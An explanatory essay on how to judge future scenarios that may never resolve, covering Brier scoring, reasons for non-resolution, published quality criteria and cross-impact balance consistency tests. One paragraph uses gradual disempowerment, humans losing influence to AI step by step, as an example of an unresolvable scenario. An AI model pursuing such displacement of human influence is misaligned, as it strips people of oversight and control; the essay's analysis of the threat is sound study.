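# How to judge scenarios that may never resolve

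## What is a scenario, and why might it never resolve?

A scenario describes how some future state could come about. Its author does not claim that it will. Military strategists, oil companies, climate scientists and government agencies write scenarios, mostly to think through choices whose consequences are too distant to predict. The word comes from the theatre. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, borrowed it for his accounts of how a war might start and escalate, after Hollywood had dropped it in favour of "screenplay".

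A forecast is narrower than a scenario. It is a probability or value that someone assigns to a stated outcome by a stated date, and anyone can check it once that date passes. Many scenarios can never be checked like that, so people who must decide whether to act on one lack the usual way to tell a good scenario from a bad one.

### Scenarios, forecasts, plans and fiction

Futures researchers have complained for decades that nobody agrees on what "scenario" means. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2019) checked this complaint by searching a library of scholarly texts going back to 1967 for the phrases "a scenario is" and "scenarios are". They found 405 passages. After dropping those that defined nothing or only explained what a scenario is not, they had 77 definitions. They sorted the most frequent words in these definitions into six features.

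| Feature | Requirement | Mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Future oriented | The account concerns a time still to come | 100 |
| External context | It covers events and conditions largely outside its users' control | 70 |
| Plausibly possible | It could happen, and its parts do not contradict each other | 70 |
| Narrative description | It takes the form of a story or description | 59 |
| Systematized set | It belongs to a group of scenarios that someone prepared together | 57 |
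| Comparatively different | It differs meaningfully from the others in the group | 23 |

A scenario differs from a plan because it describes external context. An airline's schedule for buying aircraft is a plan, because the airline decides whether to carry it out. An account of how fuel prices might triple is a scenario, because it describes conditions in which the plan would have to work.

Scenarios are harder to distinguish from fiction. Spaniol and Rowland grant that "scenarios are necessarily fiction", since nothing in them has happened yet. But a novelist can ignore what is known about the world, while a scenario writer who does so loses readers who wanted to plan with the result. A plausible scenario fits what is already known, but it need not be probable. This also distinguishes scenarios from forecasts, because a scenario writer asks what would have to happen for a future to come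 about, rather than how likely it is. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change made the same distinction in a 2014 glossary entry, reproduced by the Openmod Initiative, a network of energy modellers, which describes scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts".

A word count shows how scholars use a term, but it doesn't show whether a text with all six features is useful. Most of the texts also came from one school, Intuitive Logics, whose members build scenarios in group discussion and treat plausibility as the mark of rigour, so the prominence of plausibility in the table partly reflects the sample. Chermack (2019) took up Spaniol and Rowland's claims about definitions, theory and methods in *Response to Spaniol and Rowland*, so the matter is not settled. The last two features would also exclude an account of a single path that nobody wrote as part of a set. People still call such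 accounts scenarios, and they are no easier to judge without an outcome.

### What different scenarios claim

*Scenario types and techniques* (2006) sorts scenarios by the question the user wants answered: what can happen, how a particular target can be reached, or what will happen. These types are usually called exploratory, normative and predictive, respectively.

An exploratory scenario about a city's water supply starts from the present and follows, say, a run of dry winters through to rationing. Its author claims that this could happen. A normative scenario starts with a target, such as the city using half as much water in 2050, and works backwards to the steps that would get it there. Its author claims that the target is worth reaching and that those steps would reach it. A predictive scenario extends present trends in population and rainfall to arrive at the demand its author expects.

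The claims fail in different ways. If the dry winters never come, the exploratory scenario may still have been right about what was possible. If the city never tries to halve its water use, nobody learns whether the steps would have worked. Only the predictive scenario is plainly wrong if the year arrives and demand differs from the prediction, and some scholars would not call it a scenario. *Scenario types and techniques* includes predictions because many practitioners call them scenarios, but acknowledges that Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener would have objected. Aalto University's teaching page *Scenarios* likewise treats forecasts as a possible separate category that emphasizes accuracy.

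The term "normative" can be misleading here because some futures researchers also apply it to scenarios of feared futures. Spaniol and Rowland use it for the qualities that make a scenario good, whatever sort of future it describes.

### How a forecast gets its score

The standard measure of a probability forecast comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. For $n$ occasions, each with $r$ possible results, he proposed

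$$P=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{r}(f_{ij}-E_{ij})^2$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to result $j$ on occasion $i$, and $E_{ij}$ is 1 if that result occurred and 0 if it did not. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst possible.

GJ Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, from a public forecasting site, works through a simple case. A forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, and so a 30% chance of not happening. The event happens. The score is

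$$(1-0.7)^2+(0-0.3)^2=0.09+0.09=0.18$$

Had the event not happened, the same forecast would have scored $(0-0.7)^2+(1-0.3)^2=0.98$. (A common shorter version, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains, counts only the first of the two terms, so the 0.18 becomes 0.09.)

Overstating one's confidence worsens one's expected score. Someone who believes in a 70% chance, and says so, can expect an average score of $0.7\times0.18+0.3\times0.98=0.42$. If the same person claims certainty, the expected score worsens to $0.7\times0+0.3\times2=0.60$. Forecasters also score better if they can tell one occasion from another. In Brier's example of ten rain forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. Saying "30%" every time, which is the best anyone could do with a single repeated forecast, would have scored 0.42.

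All of this needs a value for $E$, and $E$ has no value until resolution, when observers can agree whether the described outcome occurred. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, asks that readers of a question be able to agree on this both before and after the event. Its administrators mark a question Ambiguous if what happened remains unclear. They mark it Annulled if the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them, or if one of its assumptions did not hold. Neither kind receives a score. On Metaculus, 118 forecasters answered *Before 2024, will Iran possess enough fissile material to make a warhead?*, which ended Annulled. That question had a date, and Metaculus reviews its questions for clarity, but most scenarios have had no such preparation.

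### Four reasons for non-resolution

The simplest obstacle is a horizon that is too long. Kahn and Wiener published *The Year 2000* in 1967, so readers had to wait 33 years to compare it with the real year 2000, and any decision due before then had to be made without that comparison. No present reader can expect to compare a scenario about who controls the Arctic seabed in 2200 with what happens. A long horizon also makes the outcome harder to check. Metaculus warns that good questions are harder to write for more distant dates, and question writers often assume without saying so that a data source will keep the same method.

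Other scenarios depend on a condition that never occurs. Suppose a health ministry works out how its hospitals would cope if the national grid failed for a month. If the grid doesn't fail, the ministry's account goes untested. On forecasting sites, GJ Open voids a conditional question when its condition does not occur, and Metaculus annuls it. This is fair, because a working grid gives no evidence about how hospitals would cope without one, but it would leave the ministry's careful work unscored, just like a careless guess.

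Other outcomes have no agreed measure or date. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and suggests asking instead for the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. That question can resolve, but it is a different question, since a country could keep its score and still collapse in a way the report does not measure. GJ Open acknowledges that tightly specified terms make its own questions easier to score but risk missing important ways the larger event could unfold. A scenario writer who adopts a convenient indicator may therefore get a clear result about something nobody was worried about.

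Finally, people may heed a warning and prevent what it describes. Engineers explain how a dam could fail, the owner reinforces it, and the dam stands, but a sceptic can say it would have stood anyway. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report based on a computer model called World3, is a less clear case. Goeminne and Mutombo, in *The field of scenarios*, describe its results as showing where the world was heading if no profound change occurred, and they attribute much of the later distrust of such work to a misunderstanding of its purpose. In their view, the report's main effect was to start a debate about population, resources and ecological balance. If that debate changed what people did, later data no longer test the original projection, which assumed that people would carry on as before. It is hard to establish how much the debate changed, because nobody can observe what would have happened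 without the report.

All four obstacles apply to gradual disempowerment, the thesis that humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, without a sudden takeover. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call the loss "eventual" and effectively irreversible, which makes the horizon distant and open-ended. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also permanently lost every realistic means of restoring their influence, and no observer in any given year could confirm that. The scenario is also conditional, because according to a critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), gradual scenarios share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalls, the later steps will go untested. Measurement is harder still. Kulveit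 and colleagues concede that many of the systems they discuss lack external reference points, and that apparent prosperity could mask the shift. Anyone who tries to measure it must first decide which forms of influence matter, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats as partly a value judgement, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds current discussion of the wider idea of losing control to AI "both diverse and divided". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not detect the small losses until they had already ceded authority, and that even within military AI the concept still needs a formal definition. Kulveit and colleagues also propose countermeasures. If governments adopt them and humans keep their influence, it will be very hard to tell whether the countermeasures worked or the danger never existed.

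### Why one outcome would not settle it

Even if an outcome arrived on a date and by a measure that everyone accepted, it would be weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning. For example, a careful forecaster might give a 10% chance to an event whose true chance is 10%, while a reckless one gives it 90%. One time in ten the event happens, and the careful forecaster then scores 1.62 and the reckless one 0.02, where lower is better. Over many such events, the careful forecaster averages 0.18 and the reckless one 1.46. This is why analysts typically average scores over many pairs of prediction and outcome, as the forecasting researcher Kolassa notes. Brier used 85 rain forecasts to compare stated probabilities with how often it rained, and suggested that the forecaster adjust his scale. Nobody can do the same for a scenario about the future of a whole civilisation, because it offers only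 one case and can't be repeated.

Scenarios are also harder to judge than simple forecasts because they describe how an outcome comes about as well as the outcome itself. GJ Open, in explaining why its questions are hard to specify, points out that many different situations can produce the same result. If the city from the earlier example runs out of water because its main pipeline bursts, the dry-winter scenario was right about the outcome but wrong about the cause. Alternatively, every step in the scenario could be sound, and one wet spring could still keep the reservoirs full.

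*The Current state of scenario development* (2007) explains that planners write several scenarios because the future is uncertain and people must prepare for more than the one future they expect. If a planner writes four scenarios that exclude one another, at least three will not happen, however good they are.

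## What standards have been proposed for a good scenario?

At most one of four rival scenarios will happen, so coming true can't be the only test of a good scenario. Scenario planners have mostly proposed lists of qualities that a reader can look for beforehand. These lists overlap a good deal, but their criteria apply to different things and some of them conflict, so the matter is less settled than it looks.

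### The published lists

WikiEducator's *Scenario planning for educators*, an online course, teaches five criteria that Ian Wilson set out in a 1998 book chapter. A scenario should be plausible and consistent with the main tenets of its own storyline. The scenarios in a set should differ in their underlying structures, rather than being variations on one. They should also be useful for decisions about strategy, and should challenge what an organisation already believes about its future.

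Other standards were written for narrower uses. Xiang and Clarke (2003), writing for urban planners, wanted scenarios that stretch people's thinking. *An Evaluation Framework for the Use of Scenarios in Urban Planning* (Goodspeed, 2017) lists their three requirements: plausible unexpectedness, vivid information and an "ergonomic" design, meaning that the number of scenarios, their themes and their timeframe suit the project. *Decision Maps for Distributed Scenario-Based Multi-Criteria Decision Support* (Comes, 2011), a dissertation on emergency management, requires scenarios to be consistent, coherent, complete and reliable, and sets of scenarios to be balanced as well.

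The longest and most recent list is a checklist of 24 criteria in *Designing Solutions for Uncertain Futures*, by Gall, Vallet and colleagues (2023). It is meant for designers who want to borrow existing scenarios because they lack the resources to write their own. Eleven of the criteria come from earlier literature. The other 13 come from six interviews and a workshop of a little over two hours, with 11 participants in all, who mostly worked on transport and cities. The criteria concern how people made the scenarios, as well as the scenarios' general attributes, content and presentation.

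The table sorts the criteria by what a judge would have to examine. For the designers' checklist it gives only examples.

| List | One narrative | A set of narratives | The process | The effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (1998) | Plausibility; consistency | Differentiation | None | Decision-making utility; challenge |
| Xiang and Clarke (2003) | Vivid information | Ergonomic design | None | Plausible unexpectedness |
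| Comes | Consistency; coherence; completeness; reliability | Balance | None | None |
| Gall and colleagues | Plausibility; comprehensiveness; numbers as well as story; relevance to the user's sector | A manageable number of scenarios | Participants from different backgrounds | A separate level of assessment |

A reader can check a single scenario for consistency but has to compare the whole set to judge whether the scenarios differ enough. A set can be poor even when each scenario in it is fine. According to Gall and colleagues, two scenarios tend to produce either-or thinking, and twenty are too many for designers to work with. Their interviewees mostly used three to five.

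The process column is nearly empty, even though a finished scenario rarely shows how its authors chose their assumptions. Critics complain that outsiders can't reproduce how a team developed its scenarios, and Kosow's criteria for traceability address the same problem. In *Predicting, deciding, learning*, Hulme and Dessai (2008) point out that making a scenario may benefit the people involved regardless of what the finished product is worth, and that the product may acquire a value unrelated to how people made it.

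A scenario's effect depends on who uses it. A scenario of falling oil demand might challenge what managers at one company believe but match what managers at another already think. Gall and colleagues consider such effects important but hard to measure, because too much else changes over a scenario's timescale, consultants keep their results confidential, and the staff who took part move to other jobs.

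They also distinguish the quality of a scenario from the consequences it describes, such as greenhouse gas emissions from city transport in 2030. People easily overlook this distinction. A scenario in which emissions double may be excellent even though the future it describes is bad.

### Correspondence and coherence

In 2003, Harries asked whether the quality of scenario-based decisions lies in correspondence or coherence, and what the decisions should correspond to or cohere with. Psychologists who study judgement use both terms. A judgement has correspondence if it matches something outside itself, as a good rain forecast matches the weather. It has coherence if its parts fit together or obey a rule, as when someone's probabilities for rain and no rain add up to 100%.

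A rain forecast should clearly correspond with the weather that follows, but it is not obvious what a scenario of a city's water supply in 2100 should correspond with. Nobody can compare that scenario with the year 2100, though a hydrologist can compare it with what is known today about the city's rivers. It is also unclear what a scenario must be consistent with to count as coherent. Its rainfall and reservoir figures might agree with each other but conflict with the city's population plan.

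Goodspeed describes three choices in Harries's framework. The assessment can be subjective or objective. It can give priority to the decision maker's goals or to those of the technique. It can use theoretical analysis, simulation, experiment or the study of real decisions. The second choice matters because the goals can differ. For example, a workshop might achieve the technique's goal of broadening everyone's view of the future but leave a water manager no better able to avoid rationing.

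Goodspeed sets this framework aside as too broad for his purposes, because it admits purely subjective outcomes and non-empirical methods. That is reasonable for evaluating finished planning projects when one can interview the people involved. But excluding non-empirical methods would be a serious limitation for scenarios that may never resolve, since theoretical analysis may be most of what is available.

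### Three kinds of success

Hulme and Dessai distinguish between predictive success (did the future turn out as envisaged?), decision success (did people go on to make good decisions?) and learning success (did the scenarios engage people and help them learn?). They illustrate all three with the national climate scenarios published in the UK between 1991 and 2002.

Predictive success is the easiest standard to test, but even here the results are ambiguous. *How do UK climate scenarios compare with recent observations?* (Dessai and Hulme, 2008) compared four generations of these scenarios with temperature and rainfall records. Between 1961–1990 and 1978–2007, central England warmed faster than most of the scenarios projected, particularly in summer. But the Climatic Research Unit, which led or co-led the work on all four generations, reports in *CRU's contributions to UK climate projections*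 that trends up to 2007 fell "broadly within the range" of the projections, with summer rainfall the most ambiguous.

Both statements can be true, because a trend can stay inside the outer limits of a set and still outpace most of the scenarios in it. Someone who wanted the set to span the possibilities would be fairly satisfied, but planning around a typical scenario would have meant underestimating the warming. The comparison was also an early test, since the two periods share thirteen years.

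Scenarios that predict accurately don't necessarily lead to good decisions. The Climatic Research Unit says national scenarios built with a single climate modelling framework may not lead to robust adaptation, because one framework may not fully capture the uncertainties. Robust decisions work reasonably well across a wide range of futures. So a set of scenarios could match the first decades of observations and still be a poor guide to how large a reservoir to build.

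A single outcome is a poor test of a decision, just as it is of a forecast. A government that decides not to strengthen its flood defences may go thirty years without a flood only because it was lucky with the weather. Haasnoot and Middelkoop (2012) ran into this problem in *A history of futures*, their review of six decades of scenario use in Dutch water policy.

They therefore asked whether the scenarios represented the relevant, knowable uncertainties well enough that decisions based on them might be robust. They looked at the number of scenarios, the range and variety of outcomes, and whether the scenarios followed developments over time and allowed for sudden events. All of this can be checked when a ministry adopts a set of scenarios.

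After floods in 1993 and 1995, a Dutch government committee examined whether water management was ready for climate change. It adopted three of the national weather institute's scenarios and left out the dry one. The dry summer of 2003 helped put drought on the political agenda, and the institute brought back a revised dry scenario. One dry summer is weak evidence about a changing climate, so it couldn't prove the committee wrong. But water managers have to worry about shortages as well as floods, so a critic could have objected to the omission before 2003.

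To judge learning success, Haasnoot and Middelkoop searched documents for signs that people had used earlier work. For example, a policy report might start from the results of a scenario study, or a research team might take up a question that a previous study left open. They concluded that the scenarios had helped policymakers and scientists learn about likely impacts and the effectiveness of policies. However, they had no quantitative measure of learning and relied partly on their own experience and that of colleagues who had worked on the studies. This evidence is weaker than a temperature record, but it concerns something planners probably care about more.

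### Good for what, and for whom?

*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Keeler and colleagues, 2013) argues that criteria for knowledge about the future differ from those for knowledge about the past and present, and that they can be defined relative to the knowledge's purpose. *Negotiating future climates for public policy* (Hulme and Dessai, 2008) lists pedagogic, motivational and practical functions for climate scenarios. A teacher might want a scenario that pupils can follow and remember, while an engineer sizing a storm drain needs rainfall figures and may not need a story.

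In a workshop run by Gall and colleagues, two groups ranked the same four sets of transport scenarios, one acting as a local authority and the other as a ride-hailing company. The local authority group ranked the French government's set second, while the company group ranked it last. Some of the sets contained no information on ride-hailing, so the company had little use for them, however well written.

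The people who make scenarios also differ over what makes them good. *The social and scientific values that shape national climate scenarios* (Skelton, Porter and colleagues, 2017) draws on 37 documents and 15 interviews about Dutch, Swiss and British climate scenarios. It identifies three priorities among the makers, which are advancing the science, building networks for exchanging knowledge, and meeting users' needs. The British scenarios of 2009 gave probabilities for each of 434 grid squares on land. The Dutch scenarios of 2014 treated the whole country as one unit, because the Dutch weather institute did not expect skilful predictions for small areas several decades ahead.

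Wiek and colleagues seem right that one can't rank scenarios without knowing their use. But some faults matter for almost any use. A scenario whose rainfall figures contradict each other will mislead pupils as well as engineers. Authors must also state a scenario's function in advance. Otherwise, if it informs no decision, they can always say they meant it to inspire.

### Where the criteria conflict

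Making a scenario more challenging often makes it less plausible. Managers judge plausibility partly by what they already believe, and a challenging scenario contradicts those beliefs. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* makes the related point that institutions' values and mandates influence whether a scenario makes sense to them at all. Xiang and Clarke call the desired combination "plausible unexpectedness", but the term doesn't specify how much plausibility a writer should give up for a surprise.

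Gall and colleagues cite research by Schmidt-Scheele which found that people make more use of scenarios they consider plausible, so a challenging scenario may go unused. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* draws on a psychological theory of how people cope with the stress of difficult choices to argue that scenarios focused on futures unfavourable to business as usual can even reinforce an organisation's inertia.

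Detail conflicts with probability for a mathematical reason. For any two claims $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A\text{ and }B)\leq P(A)$$

so adding a claim to a scenario can never make the whole more probable, and usually makes it less so. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability that all five happen is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. With ten such steps it is about 11%. But the extra steps are often what make a scenario useful. They give a designer something to work with and a critic something to attack.

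Wiek and colleagues call a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable", and a scenario with an 11% chance could easily meet that standard. This becomes a problem when a reader treats the detailed account as a forecast. The British climate scenarios had a similar problem. Skelton and colleagues report that users were most interested in the local scale, where confidence in the scenarios was lowest.

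Adding up the scores hides these conflicts. Suppose reviewers rate three scenarios from 1 to 5 for plausibility and for challenge. The first scores 5 for plausibility and 1 for challenge because it repeats what the managers already think. The second scores 1 and 5 because it would overturn their plans but is hard to believe. The third scores 3 and 3. All three total 6, although a manager would have different reasons for using or rejecting each. Giving one criterion more weight would break the tie, but only by assuming an answer to the dispute over which criterion matters more.

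The same thing happens when the judgements of different users are added up. Summing the two workshop rankings puts a set of three scenarios for transport in Delhi first. The local authority ranked that set first and the company ranked it second, but the total doesn't show that the company preferred another set, or why.

Adding the ratings together also lets a strength make up for a fatal fault. For example, a scenario that contradicts itself could regain the lost points by being vivid. It would be better to require every scenario to be consistent and to report the other ratings separately.

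*Future scenarios of palliative care in health system of Iran* shows how a single rating can go wrong. Twelve experts evaluated the validity of four scenarios. They found the most credible to be "climbing to the peak", in which sanctions are lifted, policy becomes coherent and home care is excellent. The authors suggested that policymakers consider this scenario. In "bottom of the valley", nearly everything goes badly.

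Some of these improvements might well help bring about the others, so the best case is less improbable than it would be if they were independent. Still, when experts find the most favourable future the most credible, they may have been rating what they hoped for. Wiek and colleagues treat plausibility and desirability as separate questions, and a single validity score can't show which one the experts answered. The mix of scenarios may have added to the problem. WikiEducator warns that setting attractive futures against unattractive ones can make scenarios less useful for decisions, and recommends scenarios that are equally compelling. If a ministry prepares only for the scenario with the highest score, it is again relying on a single forecast.

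### Do the criteria measure anything besides taste?

A forecaster might object that nobody has checked standards like vividness and differentiation against outcomes, the way people use the Brier score to check forecasts. If so, a high rating might only mean that a scenario is the kind scenario planners like.

The evidence so far doesn't refute this. More than half of the criteria in the designers' checklist came from the interviews and the workshop. Gall and colleagues assume that scenarios meeting the criteria would help designers more, but they acknowledge that testing this would take more and larger studies. Goodspeed found only 17 empirical evaluations of scenario projects across urban planning, environmental planning and management. Agreement between lists is also weak support, because later authors read earlier ones. Gall and colleagues cite Wilson, for instance, so finding plausibility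 on both lists is not independent confirmation. Critics who agree about a scenario's quality don't settle the matter either, because they may only share a taste.

Scenario planners can reply that the forecaster has chosen the wrong test, because they write scenarios to prepare people. A city that has worked out how to ration water fairly is better prepared even if the drought never comes. Goodspeed describes a version of this view from planning theory. Mastop and Faludi argued in 1997 that a blueprint for a building project succeeds if the result matches it, whereas a strategic plan performs well if and only if it plays a tangible role in the choices of the people it addresses.

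This is a good answer to the demand that scenarios come true, but a poor one to the charge that judging them is a matter of taste. Researchers could observe, at least in part, whether people are better prepared, and there would be little point in the ratings if highly rated scenarios prepared people no better than others. Mastop and Faludi's principle is also too permissive to be the only standard. Under it, a persuasive scenario based on false hydrology would count as a great success if it influenced every reservoir a city built. *Looking back on looking forward*, a review by Lempert, Hallsworth and colleagues for the European Environment Agency, notes that even well-crafted scenarios can fail to have their intended effect on policy. A judge therefore has to look at both influence and quality.

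The objection also applies more strongly to some criteria than to others. Vividness is worth having only if it helps readers, and showing that it does requires evidence about readers. Consistency needs much less evidence of this kind, because readers can know without waiting for the outcome that a self-contradictory scenario cannot happen as described.

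## Is the scenario consistent with itself?

Readers can reject a scenario for contradicting itself only if they notice the contradiction, and some contradictions appear only when someone adds up the figures or works out how each assumption would affect the others.

### Logic, numbers and causes

A scenario is logically consistent if none of its statements contradict each other. Suppose an author writes that from 2040 no human can overrule the AI system that sets a country's budget, and that parliament overrules it in 2042. A reader can see that these statements can't both be true without knowing anything about budgets or AI.

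A scenario is numerically consistent if all its figures can be true at once. If wages make up 55% of national income and the owners of AI systems and other capital receive 60%, the two shares add up to 115%, which is impossible. Readers can easily miss the error if the two figures are in different chapters.

Causal consistency is harder to define. Suppose AI makes wages collapse, consumer demand rises, and the author describes no transfer of income to the people who lost their wages. Readers can fairly ask who is buying, because the author has removed the main source of consumer spending without replacing it. The scenario could still happen, since the owners of AI companies might spend enormous sums or households might borrow for a while. A causal contradiction is therefore a weaker objection than a logical one, and an author can sometimes answer it by adding a sentence of explanation.

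Scenario writers also use "consistency" in other senses. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, found at least four in one account of how a large ecosystem study worked: fit with current knowledge, agreement within a storyline, agreement between a storyline and a computer model, and agreement between models. The first is really plausibility. Many teams rely on a computer model to catch contradictions in their stories, but Kosow points out that a model can check only the parts of the story it represents. An economic model would probably catch the 115%, but it is unlikely to have a variable for parliament.

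Kosow describes consistency as a safeguard against arbitrariness and a substitute for empirical validation, which isn't possible for scenarios. She also notes that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for plausibility. For example, a scenario in which every country disbands its army next year may contain no contradiction, but it is still implausible.

### The cross-impact balance test

Causal consistency has no agreed rules, unlike logic and arithmetic. In 2006 Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a scenario researcher in Stuttgart, proposed checking it with cross-impact balance analysis. The Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* explains the method briefly. Analysts choose the factors that matter and list the states each could take. They score how strongly each state of one factor promotes or restricts each state of every other factor, usually from −3 to +3. The scores come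 from published research or experts.

The example of the collapsing wages has three factors with two states each. The scores here are invented.

| Influence of | No transfers | Large transfers | Demand falls | Demand rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages collapse | −1 | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| Wages hold | +1 | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| No transfers | | | 0 | 0 |
| Large transfers | | | −3 | +3 |
| Demand falls | −1 | +1 | | |
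| Demand rises | 0 | 0 | | |

Collapsing wages promote falling demand because people have less to spend. Collapsing wages also weakly promote large transfers because voters press for them. Nothing in the table influences wages, because they are determined by progress in AI, which is outside the example.

In this scenario, wages collapse, there are no transfers and demand rises. To test whether rising demand is consistent with the other two states, the analyst adds up the scores it receives from them. "Demand rises" gets −2 from collapsing wages and 0 from the absence of transfers, which totals −2. "Demand falls" gets +2 and 0, which totals +2. A state passes if no rival state of the same factor has a higher total, so "demand rises" fails. "No transfers" also fails, with −1 against +1 for large transfers. "Wages collapse" passes because it ties with the other wage state at 0.

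Changing only the demand assumption doesn't make the scenario consistent. If demand falls, the sum for large transfers rises to +2, because governments try to revive spending. If the author then adds large transfers, the sum for rising demand is −2 + 3 = +1, so demand should rise. The combination of collapsing wages, large transfers and rising demand passes on every factor. Of the eight possible combinations, the only other one that passes is the one where wages hold, there are no transfers and demand rises.

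An economist might object that collapsing wages would destroy the income-tax revenue that pays for transfers. She would change the influence of collapsing wages on large transfers from +1 to −2, and on no transfers from −1 to +2. The scenario with large transfers then fails, and one with collapsing wages, no transfers and falling demand passes. Changing one disputed judgement has replaced a fairly comfortable future with a bleak one. The original scenario fails with either set of scores, so this criticism of it doesn't depend on who is right about transfers.

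*Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) lists this dependence among the method's limits. The method studies people's working assumptions about how the world behaves rather than the world itself. But it forces them to write those assumptions down as numbers, so the economist knows exactly which number to dispute.

A real study requires too many of these sums to do by hand. Analysts typically use 10 to 20 factors with two to four states each (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020, *Socio-technical energy scenarios*). Ten factors with three states each already give 59,049 combinations. Software checks them all, and usually only a few pass.

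The test is also harder to apply to scenarios about gradual change. The Cascade Institute describes a combination that passes as a stable equilibrium whose parts reinforce each other, but a society in the middle of a transformation may not be in equilibrium. With the original scores, the combination of collapsing wages, falling demand and no transfers fails the test, yet a country could easily spend several years in that condition before its government acted. Kosow reports a similar objection from researchers on social transitions, who argue that inconsistencies can be signs of change. An analyst could treat a combination that fails as a prediction that something will soon change, and then check whether the scenario's next period includes that change.

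### The IPCC's emissions scenarios

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published a widely used set of scenarios in its 2000 *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES). The set has four main storylines about how the world's population, economy and technology might develop, with emissions figures for each. According to the report, emissions scenarios usually rest on an internally consistent and reproducible set of assumptions.

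In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) applied the cross-impact balance test to the four SRES storylines and found that their internal consistency varied widely. They also used the method to construct a very large number of alternative combinations and rank them by consistency, which showed that the SRES set underrepresented storylines with highly carbon-intensive development. Kosow adds that several fully consistent scenarios were missing from the set.

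These results suggest that a group of experts can't ensure causal consistency just by discussing a story until it sounds right. They are weaker evidence against any particular storyline. The SRES team had not scored the influences between its factors, so Schweizer and Kriegler had to reconstruct them afterwards, and other analysts might have scored some of them differently. Schweizer and Kriegler also ranked the combinations by consistency alone, so their ranking doesn't show whether the more consistent ones came closer to what happened.

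### When nearly every scenario passes

Simpler tests of consistency give very different results. In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022) trained participants in a technique that intelligence analysts use. They then asked the participants to imagine that the Turkish government had banned Syrian refugees from entering the country, and to write scenarios of what might follow within six months. Participants wrote three on average, roughly a baseline, a best case and a worst case.

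The researchers rated each scenario on completeness, context, plausibility, coherence and "order effects", meaning whether the author considered what the outcomes would lead to. Scenarios were significantly more likely to rate highly on coherence than on any other criterion, and best and worst cases did as well as baselines. The scenarios participants wrote first did better on context and order effects than later ones.

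In *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis*, Wicke, Dhami and colleagues (2019) had given the same task to 40 final-year students at a Turkish university, who brainstormed instead. The students' 135 scenarios show how large the gap can be.

| Criterion | Requirement for a high rating | Share with a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | No idea contradicts another | 98.5% |
| Order effects | The potential effects of every outcome | 61.9% |
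| Context | At least three contexts, such as politics or security | 60.0% |
| Completeness | Drivers, outcomes, some assumptions and background | 56.0% |
| Plausibility | Explicit links between drivers, outcomes and assumptions | 51.9% |

Wicke and colleagues wanted to know whether students who wrote more scenarios wrote worse ones, but they couldn't calculate a correlation for coherence because the ratings hardly varied. None of the scenarios contained more than one contradiction.

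When almost every scenario passes a test, failing it can be a reason to reject a scenario, but passing it is little reason to favor one. Suppose 99 of 100 sound scenarios pass, and 97 of 100 unsound ones. A reader who picks one of these passing scenarios at random still has almost even odds of getting an unsound one. Three of the four scenarios that fail are unsound, so a failure is more informative, but it is rare.

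The SRES storylines varied so much more because Schweizer and Kriegler applied a stricter test. The students' raters looked for contradictory ideas, which a writer can avoid by being brief or vague. A scenario also fails the cross-impact test if its other assumptions favour a different state for one of its factors, even if the text never mentions the problem. Wicke and colleagues' plausibility criterion is closer to causal consistency than their coherence criterion is, and only about half the scenarios met it. The drawback of a stricter test is that experts will disagree about the scores, such as whether collapsing wages deserve a +1 or a −2, while almost anyone can agree that two sentences contradict each other.

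The students' scenarios also show that coherent scenarios can still be inaccurate. The Turkish government did introduce restrictions a few weeks after the students wrote, so the researchers could check the 176 forecasts in the students' first scenarios. Although the scenarios were almost perfectly coherent, only 44% of these forecasts proved accurate. This figure is rough because most of the forecasts were general, and the researchers counted a forecast as wrong if they found no reliable evidence that it had come true.

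### Why a longer story is less likely

Consistency is also different from probability. The IPCC gave no probabilities to its SRES scenarios and warned readers not to infer any. Two of the four scenarios it chose to represent the storylines use the same low population projection, which means only that the IPCC judged low population growth consistent with both storylines, not that it considered such growth more likely.

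A perfectly consistent scenario can still be very unlikely if it has many steps. The earlier scenario had ten steps with a probability of 0.8 each, which gave a joint probability of about 0.11. The probabilities can be multiplied even if the steps aren't independent, because each 0.8 already takes the earlier steps into account. The result depends heavily on the individual figures, since it would be about 0.35 with 0.9 for each step and about 0.03 with 0.7.

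People often think a scenario becomes more probable when details are added. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This error is called the conjunction fallacy. Every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, so the first description can't be more probable than the second.

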